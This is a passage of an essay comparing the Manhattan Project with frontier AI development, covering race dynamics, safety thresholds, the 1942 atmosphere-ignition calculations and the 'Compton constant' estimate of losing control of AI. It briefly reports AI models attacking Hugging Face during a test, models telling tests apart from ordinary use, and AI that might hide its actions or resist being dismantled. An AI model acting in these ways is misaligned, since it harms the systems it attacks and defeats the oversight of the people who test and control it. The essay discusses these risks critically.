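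In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Altman and Brockman did not specify the exact threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

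Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is serious, but it could justify never pausing alone, because there may always be a less careful competitor. Events that autumn also cast some doubt on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he added that this did not mean stopping. OpenAI then paused some of its training, so a company can evidently slow down alone for a while. Nobody knows whether it would keep doing so if a rival were about to overtake it.

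Even a clearly named event might not be enough to stop a programme. In reply to a reader, Belfield noted that accurate information about the enemy did not stop the American build-up in 1944 or 1961. He thought large programmes are hard to stop because the people and institutions that depend on them lobby for more. Feynman's failure to reconsider when Germany lost is a more innocent version of the same problem.

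### A wartime project and a commercial industry

The two efforts also differ in who runs them and what they produce:

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | One government | Investors and customers |
| **Who can stop it** | The president | Each company's leaders, or governments |
| **What the public knows** | Almost nothing until Hiroshima | The released products and many of the warnings, but not the unreleased models |
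| **Evidence of success** | One test explosion | A series of more capable models |
| **Use** | A weapon | Many uses, civilian and military |
| **Main route to disaster** | Somebody orders an attack | Misuse, or a system that acts against its makers' wishes |

The comparison still holds in part even though AI companies are privately owned. Groves and Byrnes feared an investigation if they spent $2 billion without producing a bomb, and AI executives who have raised far more money have similar reasons to keep going. The larger difference is that AI companies can sell the models they build on the way to superintelligence, whereas an unfinished bomb earned nothing. Revenue from each improvement helps fund the next, so the work has no obvious final stage at which the staff could reconsider.

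A government could still take over AI development, which would make it much more like the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes current development as mostly private, with minimal oversight, and examines a scenario in which the US government brings it under direct control. Such a takeover might end the race between American companies, but it could also bring back the secrecy that kept physicists from learning about the target.

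AI researchers can read their critics and publish their fears, which nobody at Los Alamos could do, but secrecy is still a problem. A researcher at one company cannot inspect another's unreleased models to check whether the race argument is true. During the missile scare, officials classified the estimate of four Soviet missiles above top secret, which helped prolong the scare. AI companies could do similar harm just by treating their safety problems as trade secrets.

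The bomb also had a clear test. On the morning of 16 July 1945, everyone in the desert could see that it worked. AI has no such test, so companies must define their own milestones. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Another is a doubling of the speed of AI progress that probably comes from AI doing the research. If a normal year's improvements equal a ninefold increase in the scale of training, Anthropic counts progress as twice as fast when a year's improvements equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

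These definitions are much better than none, but people can dispute whether a company has met them. To apply the second, someone has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. Scientists waiting for a sign that they should stop could easily miss it, or still be arguing about it when the next model is ready.

Barak considers AI's civilian benefits a fundamental difference from the bomb. An atomic bomb can only destroy, and a more powerful one is more dangerous, whereas a more capable self-driving car is safer. In other cases, greater capability helps people do both harm and good. Attackers can use AI to find flaws in software, and the software's makers can use it to find and repair them first. AI can also help someone design a disease or a vaccine.

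AI's civilian uses are a good reason not to treat every AI researcher as a bomb-maker. They are less convincing as a defence of AI development as a whole, because nuclear science had civilian uses too. The Chicago scientists hoped for reactors and nuclear medicine. Rotblat spent much of his career on nuclear medicine, and he could do that work without designing weapons. AI researchers often can't separate helpful uses from harmful ones so easily, since a model that is good at repairing software will usually be good at attacking it.

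### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

The atomic bomb needed someone to drop it, so scientists who stayed at Los Alamos could tell themselves that other people would decide what to do with it. AI researchers have less claim to that excuse, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had released them. But the physicists did once face a danger of this type, when they had to ask whether their first test could destroy the world by accident.

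*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe told the journalist John Horgan how the question arose. In 1942, about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley when Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If this energy made the surrounding nitrogen react too, the fire might spread around the world. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton.

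Bethe sat down to calculate and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who studied it more thoroughly. The reasoning, which three of the project's scientists set out in a technical report in 1946, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. They react at a significant rate only at billions of degrees.
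2. The reactions release energy, which heats the nuclei and, through collisions, the electrons around them.
3. Fast electrons give off radiation when they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so it carries energy out of the hot region.
4. The burning can spread only if the reactions supply energy faster than the radiation removes it. Otherwise the air cools and the reactions stop.

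Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch. Even with these assumptions, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered.

The margin of safety became smaller at extremely high temperatures. But a bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to those temperatures, according to a passage from the 1946 report in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb would have fitted into half a litre. In the larger bomb's huge fireball, radiation would also collide with hot electrons and take more energy from them. This process, Compton scattering, is named after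 Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer had gone to warn.

The three scientists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a spreading fire. They added that their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. They wrote the report a year after the first test, so it does not prove exactly what the physicists knew beforehand, though Bethe insisted that the answer was already "absolutely clear".

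Before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe's only worry was that the device that started the chain reaction, which he had helped design, might fail. But the flash was so bright and lasted so long that James Conant thought for a moment the atmosphere really had ignited.

Later calculations confirmed the result by a wide margin. Physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take both twenty times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb equal to 20 million megatons of TNT.

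### The "three in a million" figure

People who write about AI often say that Compton allowed the test because he calculated a tiny chance of disaster. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

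The number has changed in the retelling. Horgan and a 2025 Guardian article, preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, both give it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure. The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), call the story apocryphal and give the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million, which is 90 times Horgan's.

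Bethe rejected all such figures. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. The method supports Bethe, because comparing energy gained with energy lost gives a margin of safety, not a probability. If Compton did give Buck a number, he was probably expressing how confident he felt.

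Bethe was right about nitrogen, but physicists can make mistakes even when physical laws fully determine the outcome. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, compares the ignition calculation with Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test whose fallout Rotblat analysed. The designers assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it contributed a great deal, and the bomb exploded with about three times the expected force. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, while Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of superintelligence, gives a prediction of 6 megatons and an actual yield of 15.

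Ord thinks people should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error in a calculation like the one on ignition. He is not sure that the scientists managed the risk successfully, because such an error later happened in a somewhat similar case, the Castle Bravo test. The comparison is a little unfair to them. Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict what would happen, whereas the physicists studying ignition deliberately exaggerated the danger and still found a margin of safety. But exaggerating the reactions they knew about would not have protected them if they had overlooked one, as Castle Bravo's designers did with a lithium reaction.

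Ord's criticism of the procedure is more persuasive. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculation, and the people checking it wanted the bomb to go ahead. A handful of scientists decided on behalf of everyone alive that their checks were good enough. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently while another group looked for the strongest reasons not to proceed. An AI company that judges the safety of its own models has the same weakness, but it can't use wartime secrecy to justify excluding outsiders.

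### Estimates without a theory

Tegmark wants AI companies to make an equivalent calculation before they build superintelligence. He and his students call the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". They estimated how often supervision would fail if weaker, trusted AI systems supervised stronger ones in a series of steps. Tegmark himself puts the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

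Calling the estimate the "Compton constant" makes it sound firmer than it is. The calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere used well-understood forces between nuclei. Tegmark's group had no comparable law for how a superintelligent system would behave, and wrote that their method would need testing in more realistic settings.

They made the more useful point that the physicists had to settle the ignition question before one test, but companies will train and run powerful models again and again. A risk that looks acceptable once can become very large when repeated. If each occasion carries an independent 1% risk of losing control, the chance of keeping control through 100 occasions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

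Other estimates rest on personal judgement, including Evan Hubinger's that the chance of human extinction within a decade is more than 10%. Barak complains that people poll scientists for their opinions instead of doing the sort of analysis physicists could do for fission. He calls the results "cargo cult science", meaning that they look scientific but lack the substance.

He is right that a percentage can disguise ignorance, but ignorance does not make the risk small. Hubinger's figure is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, so it could be a thousand times too high and still exceed that limit. Bethe and Konopinski could replace a frightening guess with a calculation, but AI researchers have to rely largely on tests, which some models can distinguish from ordinary use.

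People also disagree about who has to prove their case. In 1939 Szilard and Fermi argued over whether to keep their work on a possible chain reaction secret. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Ord has seen the same misunderstanding in AI, where developers call a forecast conservative if it expects slow progress, while people working on safety call it conservative if it leaves room for fast progress.

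Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, sets the technical difficulties aside and asks who has agreed to the risk of building advanced AI. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. AI could bring far greater benefits than saving five minutes, so the example does not settle how much risk is worth taking. But the driver asks his passengers before risking their lives, which AI developers have not done with the public.

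### Too alarmist, too flattering or too mild

Some critics think the comparison with the bomb exaggerates the danger. Ord wrote in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war and that AI is not itself a weapon, so he hoped it would not produce the same arms race. In 2023, a reader of Barak's post dismissed the idea of AI helping hackers or makers of biological weapons as the plot of "a silly science fiction novel". The later attack on Hugging Face made that idea harder to dismiss. Ord's caution has held up better. He thinks the history of the bomb can warn people about dangers but can't serve as a map, and he compares it to another traveller's account of a nearby country.

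The comparison can also flatter AI researchers by making them the successors of Oppenheimer and Bohr, and it suggests to investors that their companies are building the most important technology in the world. Ellsberg recognised this attraction at RAND, where he and his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than generals or presidents did. He remembered that belief as "an enlivening burden". He was so sure war was coming that he did not join RAND's generous pension plan, and Belfield has heard people worried about AI make the same point about pensions. Ellsberg was sincere and worked extremely hard, but he was wrong about the Soviet missiles. AI researchers' sense of mission is likewise no evidence that their company should be the one to build superintelligence.

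Others think the comparison makes AI sound safer than it is, and their objection is the hardest to answer. Physicists could estimate the size of a bomb with pen and paper before anyone had built one, and they knew why it would explode. Another reader of Barak's post compared building modern AI to discovering fission before Newton or Galileo, because nobody has a fundamental theory of why the models work so well. An atomic bomb also has no goals and cannot copy itself or hide what it is doing, so the physicists never had to ask whether it would resist being dismantled.
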